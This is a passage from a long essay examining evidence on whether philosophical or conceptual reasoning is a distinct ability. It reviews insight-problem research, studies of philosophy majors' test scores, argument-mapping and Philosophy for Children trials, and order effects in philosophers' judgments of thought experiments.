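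Chalmers puts some disputes about consciousness in this group. Two people could agree about how a mouse's brain works and how the mouse behaves, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. But he notes that Daniel Dennett thought any question left after settling such facts was empty. Both men spent much of their careers on such questions, so if they disagree about whether this one is confused, a tester can't mark either answer wrong.

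The right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, so a mistaken diagnosis can also end a debate that is substantive. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words carefully. Chalmers, however, thinks verbal disputes affect the literature on almost every question of the form "What is X?", including "What is knowledge?" and "What is justice?", though he adds that each debate also has a substantive part.

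### Bartlett's "epistemological intelligence"

The philosopher and psychologist Steven James Bartlett has made the most direct claim that this sort of skill is a separate ability. In *Epistemological Intelligence* (2017), he argues that the skills for examining and correcting the concepts people think with are a distinct variety of human intelligence, one especially important to philosophers. He thinks few people have these skills, and that the psychological make-up of many philosophers makes these skills harder to develop.

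Bartlett argues by describing the skills and the people who lack them, which can't show that the skills are separate from general intelligence. That would take test scores, and nobody seems to have published a validated test of epistemological intelligence, or of dissolving questions more generally. Without one, nobody can know how rare the skills are either. Even if they are rare, that wouldn't show they are separate, because exceptional skill at anything difficult is rare, including at matrix puzzles.

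His point about philosophers' psychology may even count against him. A philosopher who has defended a theory for thirty years and can't see that the question it answers is confused may still be able to find the confusion in someone else's work. In that case she lacks a thinking disposition, the willingness to question her own concepts, but her ability may be ordinary.

### Insight problems

Since nobody has a test of dissolving questions, the nearest substitute is probably the insight problem, a puzzle that people usually solve only after they start to see it differently. Günther Knoblich and his colleagues introduced a well-known set in 1999. Each puzzle is a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, and the person has to make it true by moving one stick. One of these is:

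III = III + III

Most people try to change the numbers, because that is how arithmetic usually works, but no such change helps. The solution is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign so that it lies flat, which makes the plus sign an equals sign:

III = III = III

To find this, a person has to stop assuming that only the numbers can change, just as the campers had to stop assuming that "going round" meant only one thing. If some people are especially good at dropping assumptions, they might do well on both kinds of problem.

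Psychologists disagree about whether insight is ordinary problem-solving or a special process. On the first view, as Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2017) explain in *Working Memory Facilitates Insight Instead of Hindering It*, people with better working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time) should solve more insight problems. On the second, working memory should make no difference or even get in the way.

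Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018), in *Much Ado About Aha!*, gave 318 adults 40 insight problems, including matchstick equations, along with four tests of fluid reasoning and 13 of working memory. Working memory predicted 51.8 per cent of the variance in performance on the insight problems (a correlation of about 0.72), and fluid reasoning shared 84.6 per cent of it (about 0.92). The link with working memory was just as strong for problems people said they had solved by sudden insight as for those they had solved without it. Age, motivation, anxiety and openness to experience did not account for this link.

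Chuderski and Jastrzębski went slightly too far in concluding that there is little to insight beyond working memory. If working memory were all that insight and reasoning shared, they could correlate at no more than 0.72, even if working memory and reasoning were identical. They actually correlate at 0.92, so they must share something else as well. This doesn't weaken the case against a separate ability, because fluid reasoning tests already measure most of whatever else insight needs. Reasoning leaves only about 15 per cent of the variance in insight unexplained, and some of that could come from vocabulary or skill at picturing shapes.

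In reply to the earlier paper, DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2017) argued in *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* that substantial evidence shows people sometimes find insights more easily when they control their thinking less. They think controlled thinking and looser association both contribute, and that the balance depends on the person and the situation. Psychologists have asked people to solve problems while keeping other things in mind. As this load increased, people found fewer solutions by working step by step, but the number they found by sudden insight hardly changed.

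These results may conflict less than they seem to. Being relaxed could make the decisive step easier to find, while people with good working memories still solve more puzzles overall because working memory helps them understand each puzzle and check the solution. The experiments with extra load are evidence of a different mental process, but the correlation of 0.92 is more relevant to whether people differ in it independently of their reasoning.

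It is still unclear how much of this carries over to confused questions. Someone who takes a matchstick test knows that there is a solution and that it involves moving one stick. If changing the numbers fails, she has good reason to question her assumptions. The campers had no such hint. They thought they were asking an ordinary question about a man and a squirrel, and they could have kept finding arguments for their own side. Insight problems leave out the step of noticing that something is wrong with the question, which may be the hardest part of dissolving it.

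Insight problems also differ from philosophical ones in how the answer is checked. Anyone can see that III = III = III is true, but a person who thinks she has dissolved the problem of free will has to judge whether she has explained everything that troubled people or just changed the subject. So the insight studies are good evidence that seeing a problem differently needs no special ability, but they leave open whether one is needed to notice a confusion or to judge that nothing is left to explain.

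### Profound-sounding nonsense

One line of research does ask people to judge language that may mean nothing. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues asked people to rate how profound sentences were that a computer had randomly assembled from impressive words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". People who gave them higher ratings tended to do worse on tests of cognitive reflection and verbal intelligence. Because some people call everything profound, the researchers also compared these ratings with ratings of real motivational quotations.

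This task is closer to Carnap's concerns than matchstick problems are, because nobody tells the participants that some of the sentences are random. But participants are asked to rate how profound each sentence is, so they might reasonably assume that a researcher wouldn't show them nonsense, and then find a meaning in it. The sentences also differ from most confused questions. They are vague throughout, whereas "Does the man go round the squirrel?" contains only clear, everyday words. A person who distrusts grand language will do well on Pennycook's sentences but may still argue about the squirrel. The ratings also correlated with reflection and verbal intelligence, so they provide little support for a separate ability.

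### What a fair test would need

A fair test would mix confused disputes with real ones and not tell people at first that some were confused. The disputes could come in matched pairs, because the same words can express a confused dispute in one conversation and a real one in another. In one version, two climbers argue about whether Everest or Chimborazo is higher. One measures from sea level, which makes Everest higher, and the other from the centre of the Earth, which makes Chimborazo higher, and each accepts the other's figures. In the other version, both measure from sea level but trust different surveys. Only the first dispute is verbal, although the climbers say the same things in both. Participants would have to say what, if anything, the climbers still disagree about.

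The scoring should also penalise people for calling real disputes confused. Suppose a test has 20 confused disputes and 20 real ones. One person calls 18 of the confused disputes and 14 of the real ones confused. Another calls 13 of the confused disputes and two of the real ones confused. The first person identifies more of the confused disputes, but her rates for the two kinds differ by only 20 percentage points (90 minus 70), while the second person's differ by 55 (65 minus 10), so the second is much better at telling them apart.

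Halfway through the test, the researchers could tell everyone that some of the disputes are confused. This would show how many of the people doing badly had only lacked the habit of looking for confusion. The researchers would also need the same people's scores on vocabulary, fluid reasoning, and a second test in another format, such as restating a dispute without its key word.

The main difficulty is that disputes about mountains may be too easy to reveal much about philosophical skill, while disputes about consciousness have no agreed answers. The history of science might supply harder examples with known answers. People once assumed that two distant events must either happen at the same time or not. Einstein showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving, so the question was incomplete, whereas Ostwald's chemists turned out to have a real question after all. Researchers could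 describe such a dispute using only what people knew at the time, and ask whether anything was really at issue. They would have to choose obscure cases, because anyone who has studied physics already knows Einstein's result.

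## Philosophy students' test scores and reasoning courses

Philosophy students spend years practising how to judge arguments and show that some questions rest on confusions. If conceptual reasoning is a separate ability, their courses might improve it while barely improving their other abilities.

American philosophy majors do unusually well on two admissions tests, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate schools and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The GRE has a verbal and a mathematical section, and the LSAT consists largely of questions about arguments. Philosophers have pointed to these scores since the 1980s, and many departments advertise them.

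Philosophy may have made these students better at the tests, people who were already good at them may have chosen philosophy, or both. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed the earlier research and found no strong evidence either way. They also gave a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, who already scored far above the general population. So trained philosophers probably score high on that test at least partly because people who are good at it are more likely to choose philosophy.

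### Scores before and after college

A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) returned to the question with a much larger dataset in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*. They analysed surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students filled in one survey at the start of their first year, when they reported their SAT scores, and another at the end of their last. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any GRE or LSAT scores. From 2010, the surveys included the Habits of Mind questionnaire, which is mostly about curiosity and intellectual rigour, and the Pluralistic Orientation questionnaire, which is mostly about open-mindedness.

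Philosophy attracted students who were already good with words. Each additional standard deviation in SAT verbal score was associated with 57 per cent higher odds of majoring in philosophy. For the two questionnaires, the increases in odds were 34 and 13 per cent. SAT mathematics scores made no significant difference.

Prinzing and Vazquez then adjusted for these differences. If philosophy only attracts able people and teaches them nothing that the tests measure, a philosophy major and a business major who had the same SAT scores at 18 should do equally well on the GRE at 22. For the questionnaires, the researchers adjusted for students' first-year answers.

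| Measure | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Difference in standard deviations | Philosophy's rank among majors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | – | – | Not significant | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | – | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | – | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The differences on the two admissions tests are probably smaller than the figures in the fourth column. A gap of 33 points equals 0.48 standard deviations only if one standard deviation is about 69 points, but GRE Verbal scores in those years had a standard deviation of more than 100. Prinzing and Vazquez seem to have used the narrower spread among students with similar SAT scores. Measured against the full spread, the GRE gap is about 0.3 standard deviations and the LSAT gap about 0.2.

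Only a minority of students take either test. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign that high SAT scores predict taking the tests more strongly among philosophy majors than among other students, as would be expected if only the best philosophy students took them. The results were almost the same when they used a second method that gave extra weight to students in other subjects who resembled philosophy majors in SAT scores, family income, parents' education, politics and several other ways.

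Error in the SAT scores can't explain much either. Suppose philosophy majors started college with verbal skills worth 50 more GRE points than other students'. If the reported SAT scores have a reliability of 0.90, adjusting for them removes about 45 of those points and leaves 5, far fewer than 33.

A more serious problem, which Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, is that the SAT has no section on logic. Two students with equal SAT scores may have differed in skill with arguments before college, and the better one may have been more likely to choose philosophy. Students who struggle with arguments may also drop philosophy for another subject, which would raise the average among those who stay. Because departments advertise their LSAT results, some students determined to get into law school may choose philosophy for that reason, then prepare harder for the test than other applicants.

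Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* that the American Philosophical Association, which has an obvious interest in the answer, paid for their research. They have published their code, though, and they cite a similar result from one other team. In a 2024 study, Farieta and Delprato matched Colombian student teachers who had studied philosophy with similar ones who hadn't. The philosophy students did better on a test of reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text.

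So philosophy probably improves some scores, but it is less clear which ability improves. When these students took the GRE, its verbal section consisted of antonyms, analogies, sentences with missing words, and questions about reading passages, so much of it measured vocabulary, which is part of comprehension-knowledge. Students who spend four years reading difficult prose will learn words, but reading is probably not the whole explanation, since English and history students also read a great deal and scored lower.

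The lack of any difference in GRE Quantitative scores doesn't show that philosophy improves only reasoning about arguments, because that section tests school mathematics. Physics and engineering students practise mathematics every week and most philosophy students don't, so a small general improvement among philosophy students could easily go unnoticed. Until 2002 the GRE also had an analytical section, with logic puzzles that were closer to fluid reasoning, but Prinzing and Vazquez do not report scores on it.

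### A seminar in argument mapping

A philosophy degree involves many kinds of work, so it is hard to say which part helps. Simon Cullen and his colleagues studied a course at Princeton University in which first-year students did little except analyse arguments. The students drew argument maps, which are tree diagrams that show which claims support or oppose others.

Suppose a text gives a shortened version of the earlier argument about blame: "If physical law fixes everything people do, nobody could ever have acted otherwise. So nobody would deserve blame." A map of this argument, with an objection added, might look like this:

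- Conclusion: if physical law fixes everything people do, nobody deserves blame.
  - Because:
    - if physical law fixes everything people do, nobody could ever have acted otherwise; and
    - nobody deserves blame for what they could not have avoided (the text does not state this).
      - However:
        - a man who had promised to be elsewhere stayed in a room, unaware that the door was locked, so he could not have left; and
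        - he still deserves blame for staying.

The two premises share one "because", since neither supports the conclusion without the other. Premises that supported it independently would each have their own. The student has to supply the second premise, and the software gives it a dashed border to show that the author left it out. The objection is attached to that premise rather than the conclusion, so someone could accept it and still believe the conclusion for another reason. The map shows where to direct the objection, but not whether it succeeds.

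*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on 105 students who took the seminar between 2013 and 2017, in classes of 15. In a typical three-hour session, students worked in twos and threes to map three or four passages from contemporary philosophers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson on abortion. Instructors walked round and helped but rarely explained the reading. For homework, students spent about five and a half hours a week mapping new passages, and they revised their maps after getting comments. They received written feedback every week but no grades during the term.

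The 56 students in the comparison group were also in their first year at Princeton. Many had wanted to take the seminar but had not got in because places were limited. Everyone took one set of LSAT logical reasoning questions at the start of the term and another about 12 weeks later. In these questions, students read a short argument and identify, for example, an assumption it depends on or a fact that would weaken it. A simple argument might be that yellow must make people hungry because a café sold more cake after painting its walls yellow. The answer that weakens this most is that the café also halved its prices that week.

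The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on the second test, compared with 0.5 more in the comparison group. Cullen and colleagues give the difference as 0.71 standard deviations and call it large. However, the seminar students had started 1.5 questions behind, and students with low first scores tended to improve more anyway, by 0.4 of a question for each question they were behind. This accounts for 0.6 of the 2.1-question difference and leaves 1.5. The 0.71 is also based on how much students' improvements varied. Their scores on the first test varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 questions. Dividing the remaining 1.5 questions by 4.1 gives about 0.37 standard deviations, which is still a respectable gain for one term.

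The university's enrolment rules prevented Cullen and colleagues from assigning students at random. The two groups had similar SAT scores and planned similar majors, but students admitted by application may have been more committed, and those who had just spent a term on arguments may have tried harder on the second test. The comparison group also didn't spend as much time analysing arguments without maps. Cullen and colleagues therefore can't say whether the maps helped or whether ten hours a week of any careful argument analysis would have worked as well.

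*An accessible and user friendly argument mapping app* (2023), a Daily Nous guest post promoting the app, lists an effect size of about 0.7 for a term-long argument mapping course and 0.38 for a term-long course combining philosophy and critical thinking. But measured gains depend heavily on the test. Many earlier mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues cite recent research in which students took both this test and LSAT questions, and their gains were three times as large on the California test. They suggest that the California test's poor quality may partly explain the difference. Random error alone would make gains look smaller, so a likelier reason is that the test's two versions share some questions, which students see again at the end of the course.

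Cullen and colleagues also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 by students in a large introductory philosophy course, all on the same topics. The grader didn't know who had written each essay. The seminar essays scored higher for structure (6.7 against 5.3 out of 9), for presenting the arguments accurately (6.9 against 5.5) and for understanding them (7.5 against 5.8). The samples are small, and nobody had compared the students' essays before the course.

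These essays come closer to testing conceptual reasoning than the LSAT does, because every LSAT question has a correct answer. But the grader's three scores measured how well students understood and presented other people's arguments. A student could have got full marks on all three and still been bad at judging whether the arguments were good.

### Philosophy for Children

Researchers have run proper randomised trials of philosophy lessons for children, but not of university courses. Matthew Lipman developed Philosophy for Children in New Jersey in 1970, and schools in about 60 countries have adopted it. In a typical lesson, pupils sit in a circle and hear a story or watch a short film. They suggest questions about it, such as whether it is ever right to lie, and vote for one to discuss. Pupils have to give reasons for what they say, and the teacher asks for counterexamples and points out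 hidden assumptions.

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, paid for two trials. *Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) reports on the first, which involved 48 primary schools with many disadvantaged pupils. The researchers randomly chose 22 schools to start philosophy lessons in early 2013, while the other 26 waited. Teachers had two days of training, and most schools held about one lesson a week for just under a year.

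The main outcome was how much 1,529 pupils had progressed in national tests between the ages of about 7 and 11. Those who had philosophy lessons progressed 0.12 standard deviations more in reading and 0.10 more in mathematics, which Gorard and colleagues describe as about two extra months of progress in each subject. Progress in writing barely differed (0.03). Among pupils poor enough to get free school meals, the reading difference was 0.29.

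The philosophy pupils, however, started 0.16 standard deviations behind in reading and finished still 0.04 behind. Such gaps tend to shrink without any help, because some of the initial difference is luck. The spread of the published gains implies that reading scores at 7 and 11 correlated at about 0.6, so the gap would probably have shrunk to about 0.10 without the lessons. The lessons can then account for only about 0.06, half the published effect.

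Even the published effect could easily be due to chance. Gorard and colleagues assigned whole schools to the lessons, and pupils at the same school tend to progress at similar rates, so the 1,529 pupils provide much less information than they would if assigned individually. If a tenth of the variation in progress lies between schools, chance alone would produce a reading difference of at least 0.12, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Gorard and colleagues say in their report that the reading and mathematics results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they give no significance test. The journalist Billy Camden reported in *Schools Week* that critics complained about the lack of a test and that the Education Endowment Foundation defended the method.

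The second trial was much larger. In *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021) compared 75 schools that they had assigned to the programme with 123 that they had not. They found no evidence of an effect on reading or mathematics, either for all pupils or for disadvantaged pupils. Pupils who had the lessons were also no more likely to say that they were good at explaining their ideas or could work with people who disagreed with them.

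According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial*, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level after two years, including six that never started. This could have hidden a small benefit. If those 35 schools gained nothing, an effect of 0.12 in the other 40 would appear as an average of 0.06 across all 75. Among the programme's teachers, 96 per cent thought their pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions, and 93 per cent thought their pupils had become better at expressing their views. Teachers can notice changes that a two-question survey misses, but after putting in so much work, they may also see the changes they hope to see.

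Neither result is much evidence about conceptual reasoning, because reading and mathematics tests don't measure it. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021), a father whose daughters enjoyed their philosophy lessons asked why anyone had expected the lessons to improve children's maths. A Durham University thesis, *An Evaluation of the 'Philosophy for Children' programme*, describes a more relevant comparison, which measured critical thinking among nine- and ten-year-olds and found no evidence that the lessons had improved it.

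### Argument analysis and matrix puzzles

If students improved on unfamiliar arguments after a reasoning course but not on matrix puzzles, that would support a separate ability. Improvement only on exercises like those in the course would mean they had learned a technique.

The Princeton results show that the students learned more than a technique specific to the task they practised. They practised by drawing maps of long philosophical passages, and they improved at LSAT multiple-choice questions about short arguments on everyday subjects. But the two tasks involve similar steps, such as separating premises from conclusions and finding what an argument leaves unsaid, so the skill did not have to transfer very far. The gain is probably not just a new willingness to look for flaws, because LSAT questions already give every test-taker instructions on what to look for.

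Cullen and colleagues did not give their students matrix puzzles, and Prinzing and Vazquez had no matrix scores either. So the best evidence that philosophical training improves reasoning about arguments can't show whether the training also improves other abilities.

Studies of children have come closer to the right comparison. In the first English trial, 2,821 pupils took the Cognitive Abilities Test before and after the year of philosophy lessons. In the verbal part, pupils classify words and complete analogies, and the non-verbal part includes matrix puzzles. The pupils who took philosophy gained slightly more than the others on the verbal (0.08 standard deviations), spatial (0.07) and non-verbal (0.04) parts, and slightly less on the number part (−0.01).

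Gorard and colleagues say in their summary that all of the gain came from the verbal part, which would suggest a selective effect. But their own figures show a larger advantage in test points on the spatial part (1.5) than on the verbal part (1.1). On each of the three parts other than the verbal one, gains also varied about twice as much among the philosophy pupils as among the others, although gains in total scores varied about equally in the two groups. This is odd, and errors in the data seem a more likely explanation than the lessons. The differences are so small and the scores so doubtful that the trial can't show whether the effect was selective, general or absent.

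Some smaller studies that Gorard and colleagues review found general gains. In 1999, Neil Mercer and his colleagues reported on 60 pupils aged about nine or ten in Milton Keynes, some of whom took nine lessons in how to discuss and reason together. The lessons taught the kind of discussion that Philosophy for Children depends on, though they were not part of that programme. Pupils who took them improved more than the others on Raven's matrices. In Madrid, Roberto Colom and his colleagues found that pupils at a private school that used Philosophy for Children scored 0.44 standard deviations higher in general ability than pupils at another school. If these results are right, discussing arguments improves reasoning in general, which counts against a separate ability.

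But Mercer's study was small, and the Madrid researchers compared only two schools, without assigning pupils at random. Small studies in this field have also been a poor guide to large ones. In Dundee, Topping and Trickey reported a gain of 0.7 on the Cognitive Abilities Test after 16 months of weekly lessons, but had complete data for only 115 of 177 pupils. The English trial tested far more pupils with a newer edition of the same test and found a gain of only 0.07, though after fewer months of lessons.

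Other results look more like the effect of learning a technique. Studies of Philosophy for Children found larger effects when they used Lipman and his institute's own reasoning test than when they used tests of literacy and numeracy. The reasoning test measures skills that Philosophy for Children teaches, so pupils who had spent a year on those skills had an advantage over pupils who had not.

The studies suggest that adults can learn a modest skill at analysing arguments and apply it to new arguments of a similar kind. They do not show that this skill develops separately from fluid reasoning, because the studies of adults did not measure fluid reasoning and the studies of children had conflicting results on this question.

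A university could use a lottery to assign places in a popular seminar on argument, though Prinzing and Vazquez are surely right that few students would let a coin toss decide their major. The Princeton course had more interested students than places. Those who missed out could be offered an equally demanding seminar on another subject, such as statistics. Both groups could take LSAT questions, matrix puzzles and a vocabulary test before the seminars, after them and again a year later. They could also write short assessments of an argument with no agreed answer, and philosophers from rival schools would mark these without knowing who had written them. If the argument students improved on the LSAT questions and the assessments, but their matrix scores rose no more than the statistics students' did, that would be a selective change, which nobody has yet looked for properly.

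## How trained philosophers judge thought experiments

A one-term course may be too short to build an ability, but professional philosophers have practised for years. If philosophical reasoning is an ability that training develops, it should show in their work, much of which involves judging imaginary cases.

Suppose a man driving through the countryside looks at a barn and thinks, "That's a barn." He is right, and he can see it clearly. But he has no idea that the area is full of fake barns and that this is the only real one. Many philosophers say he doesn't know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. If they are right, knowledge can't simply be true belief backed by good reasons, since the man has both.

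In the method of cases, a philosopher describes a situation, reaches a verdict about it and uses the verdict to test a general theory. The Brains Blog's *Forming Impressions* describes the standard picture, in which these verdicts come from intuition and philosophers treat them like data. Since the early 2000s, however, researchers have reported that ordinary people's verdicts change with irrelevant factors such as the order of the cases, though some of these findings have not replicated.

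Many philosophers answer with the expertise defence, which holds that trained philosophers are experts, like lawyers and mathematicians, so their verdicts deserve more trust than other people's. Tobia et al. point out that this defence works only if philosophers' verdicts are both different from ordinary people's and better.

Philosophers do seem to think about knowledge differently from other people. Leiter Reports' *Is the philosopher's concept of knowledge an outlier?* (2020) quotes research in which academics from other fields and laypeople had similar concepts of knowledge, while philosophers had a substantially different one. It is much harder to show that philosophers' verdicts are better, because there is no independent way to check who is right about cases like the barn. Critics of the expertise defence add that philosophers never get the prompt feedback on their verdicts that makes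 people experts at chess or weather forecasting. Most researchers have therefore tested a more modest claim, that irrelevant details sway philosophers less than they sway other people.

### Philosophers' reflection scores

Philosophers do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers. Jonathan Livengood and his colleagues gave it to more than 4,000 people for "Philosophical Temperament" (2010). Those trained in philosophy did up to three times better than the rest, according to *One Way To Do Philosophy*, and still did better than people with the same amount of education.

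"Three times better" makes the difference sound larger than it is, because many people score close to zero on this test. In a later sample, people who had a PhD in philosophy or were studying for one scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, on average, than everyone else. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen philosopher would outscore a randomly chosen person from the rest about 59 per cent of the time.

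Skill with numbers probably doesn't explain the advantage, since American philosophy majors are not unusually good at mathematics. Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* describes research in which people thought aloud while solving non-mathematical versions of the test. The best predictor of their scores was how often they stopped to reconsider their first answer, so philosophers may well do this more than other people.

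Livengood and his colleagues couldn't tell whether philosophy had made these people reflective or reflective people had chosen philosophy. They suggested following the same people over time. Judging by the scores of first-week philosophy students, reflective people choosing philosophy is probably at least part of the explanation.

### The order and wording of moral dilemmas

In the best-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge pushing more harshly.

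In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases to philosophers, academics from other fields and non-academics. The table shows how many rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

| Group | Switch first (%) | Push first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophy PhDs with expertise in ethics | 50 | 75 |

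People who saw Push first tended to judge it harshly and then judge Switch to match. Those who saw Switch first were less likely to adjust their rating of Push. Philosophers were no better than anyone else at avoiding this influence. The order in which someone reads about the two actions can't change whether they are morally equal, so trying to be consistent, though usually a virtue in a philosopher, doesn't justify the difference.

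Three years later the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, looked for something that would reduce order effects. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much.

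Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they already had a stable opinion about it were as susceptible to the order of the cases as the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two actions equally when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The shift was larger among the specialists, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

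Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the question was worded in terms of how many would be saved, 32 per cent of philosophers and 43 per cent of non-philosophers took the risk. When it was worded in terms of how many would die, 79 per cent of philosophers and 83 per cent of non-philosophers did.

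The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be reasonable, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the two descriptions aren't equivalent. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people saw as on the first. Instead, answers to the second were closer to an even split. They add that experts on framing would presumably have known the numbers were meant to be exact.

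Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports somewhat better results for philosophers. They tested five biases in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, Carl can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that Carl should do this when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers. But wording still affected their answers to a problem like the one about the disease, even though this bias is the most famous of the five.

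Horvath and Wiegmann call the shark result a genuine advantage for philosophers, but the evidence is weak. A significant effect in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. Across all five cases, the effect was larger among laypeople, but not significantly so. Horvath and Wiegmann think the result is "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which biases philosophers would escape.

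### Following students through a philosophy degree

Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a study of the kind that Livengood's group had wanted. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed 226 students of philosophy or cognitive science at the University of Warsaw, asking them about the same ten thought experiments up to seven times over three and a half years. They combined each answer with the student's confidence to give a score from −5 (a completely confident "no") to +5 (a completely confident "yes").

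At first, both groups tended to say that the man knew he was looking at a barn. The philosophy students discussed this case at length in their first semester. Afterward, their scores fell by almost two points relative to the other group's, and from then on they tended to say that he didn't know. Their answers changed similarly on another much-discussed case about knowledge.

They did not discuss a case called Truetemp, in which a device in a man's head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he has no idea why he has them. Philosophy students' answers to this case changed much less, even though it is also about knowledge.

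Maćkiewicz and his colleagues compared three possibilities. If students learn a general method for judging cases, their verdicts should change in every area of philosophy. If they learn a separate skill for each area, a course on knowledge should change their verdicts on the Truetemp case as well as the barn case. Under the third possibility, "restricted expertise", each skill covers only one concept or part of one. Only restricted expertise fitted the results, because most of the verdicts that changed were on cases the students had studied.

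This lack of transfer counts against a general philosophical skill, as it would in any subject. A child who improves on only two multiplication problems has probably memorised the answers rather than learned to multiply. Maćkiewicz and his colleagues doubt that judging a single kind of case should be called a skill at all. They think most of the students had simply adopted the standard interpretations their teachers taught them.

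The barn case supports this suspicion. In experiments published in 2016, even specialists in the theory of knowledge tended to say that people in similar cases do know. The students may therefore have learned a textbook answer that many experts don't give when asked.

The results are less clear than the three-way comparison suggests. Some cases left students little room to improve. For example, most already refused to spend their lives in a machine that gives them any experiences they like, as philosophers usually recommend, so a better method of judging might not have changed their verdicts. Truetemp is a fairer test because students' scores were close to the middle of the scale. Over the first semester, the cognitive science students moved about 1.7 points towards saying that the man knew the temperature, while the philosophy students moved about 0.6 points the other way. If the first group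 shows what would have happened without the philosophy course, the course made a difference of more than two points on a case it didn't cover.

Maćkiewicz and his colleagues don't count this as transfer, since most of the gap came from the students who weren't taking the course. That seems reasonable, but the result depends heavily on an imperfect comparison group, because the cognitive science students also had 150 hours of compulsory philosophy. Chance must also have produced some of the smaller changes. With 12 questions and six intervals between surveys, the researchers could expect three or four significant differences between the groups even if philosophy courses had no effect.

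### Skill in arguments instead of verdicts

Results from undergraduates may not apply to professionals, and some philosophers think these studies test the wrong thing. Timothy Williamson has asked who ever claimed that philosophers surpass undergraduates at thought experiments as dramatically as chess grandmasters surpass beginners. He includes among philosophers' skills analysing texts closely, constructing and evaluating arguments, and applying general concepts to particular situations with attention to detail. Max Deutsch denies that the method of cases depends on intuition at all. He thinks the important part of the barn case is the reason for the verdict, that the man could easily have been looking at a fake, and that people can assess this reason whatever their first reaction was.

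This reply matters because conceptual reasoning includes weighing arguments, and a first verdict may involve little of that. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite 1991 research in which Deanna Kuhn found philosophy graduate students much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. In 2022, Schindler and Saint-Germier found that people with philosophy PhDs were better than laypeople at identifying which details of a thought experiment matter, though only slightly. Neither result shows that the skill is separate from general intelligence, since people who get into philosophy graduate programs are likely to be unusually intelligent.

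The 2012 study suggested that philosophers sometimes choose a principle to fit verdicts influenced by the order of the cases, rather than using arguments to correct those verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This would explain why pushing is worse than diverting the trolley. Of the philosophers who had seen the cases in an order that made them look different, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen them in the opposite order. Among PhDs with expertise in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

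But in 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect had disappeared. The researchers did find a different effect. Some people had seen a version in which a lever drops the victim in front of the trolley, and others had seen the usual push. Among philosophers, 32 per cent of the lever group said that it was morally better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way, compared with 22 per cent of the push group. Other academics showed no clear difference. So the cases philosophers have just read may influence their principles, but nobody yet knows how often this happens.

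The experiments also gave philosophers only a few minutes with a questionnaire, whereas philosophers normally spend months on a paper and have colleagues look for mistakes in it. The results are good evidence that philosophers lack a special ability to give stable first verdicts, but they provide little evidence about whether philosophers reach better conclusions after a long argument.

### What disagreement does to a test

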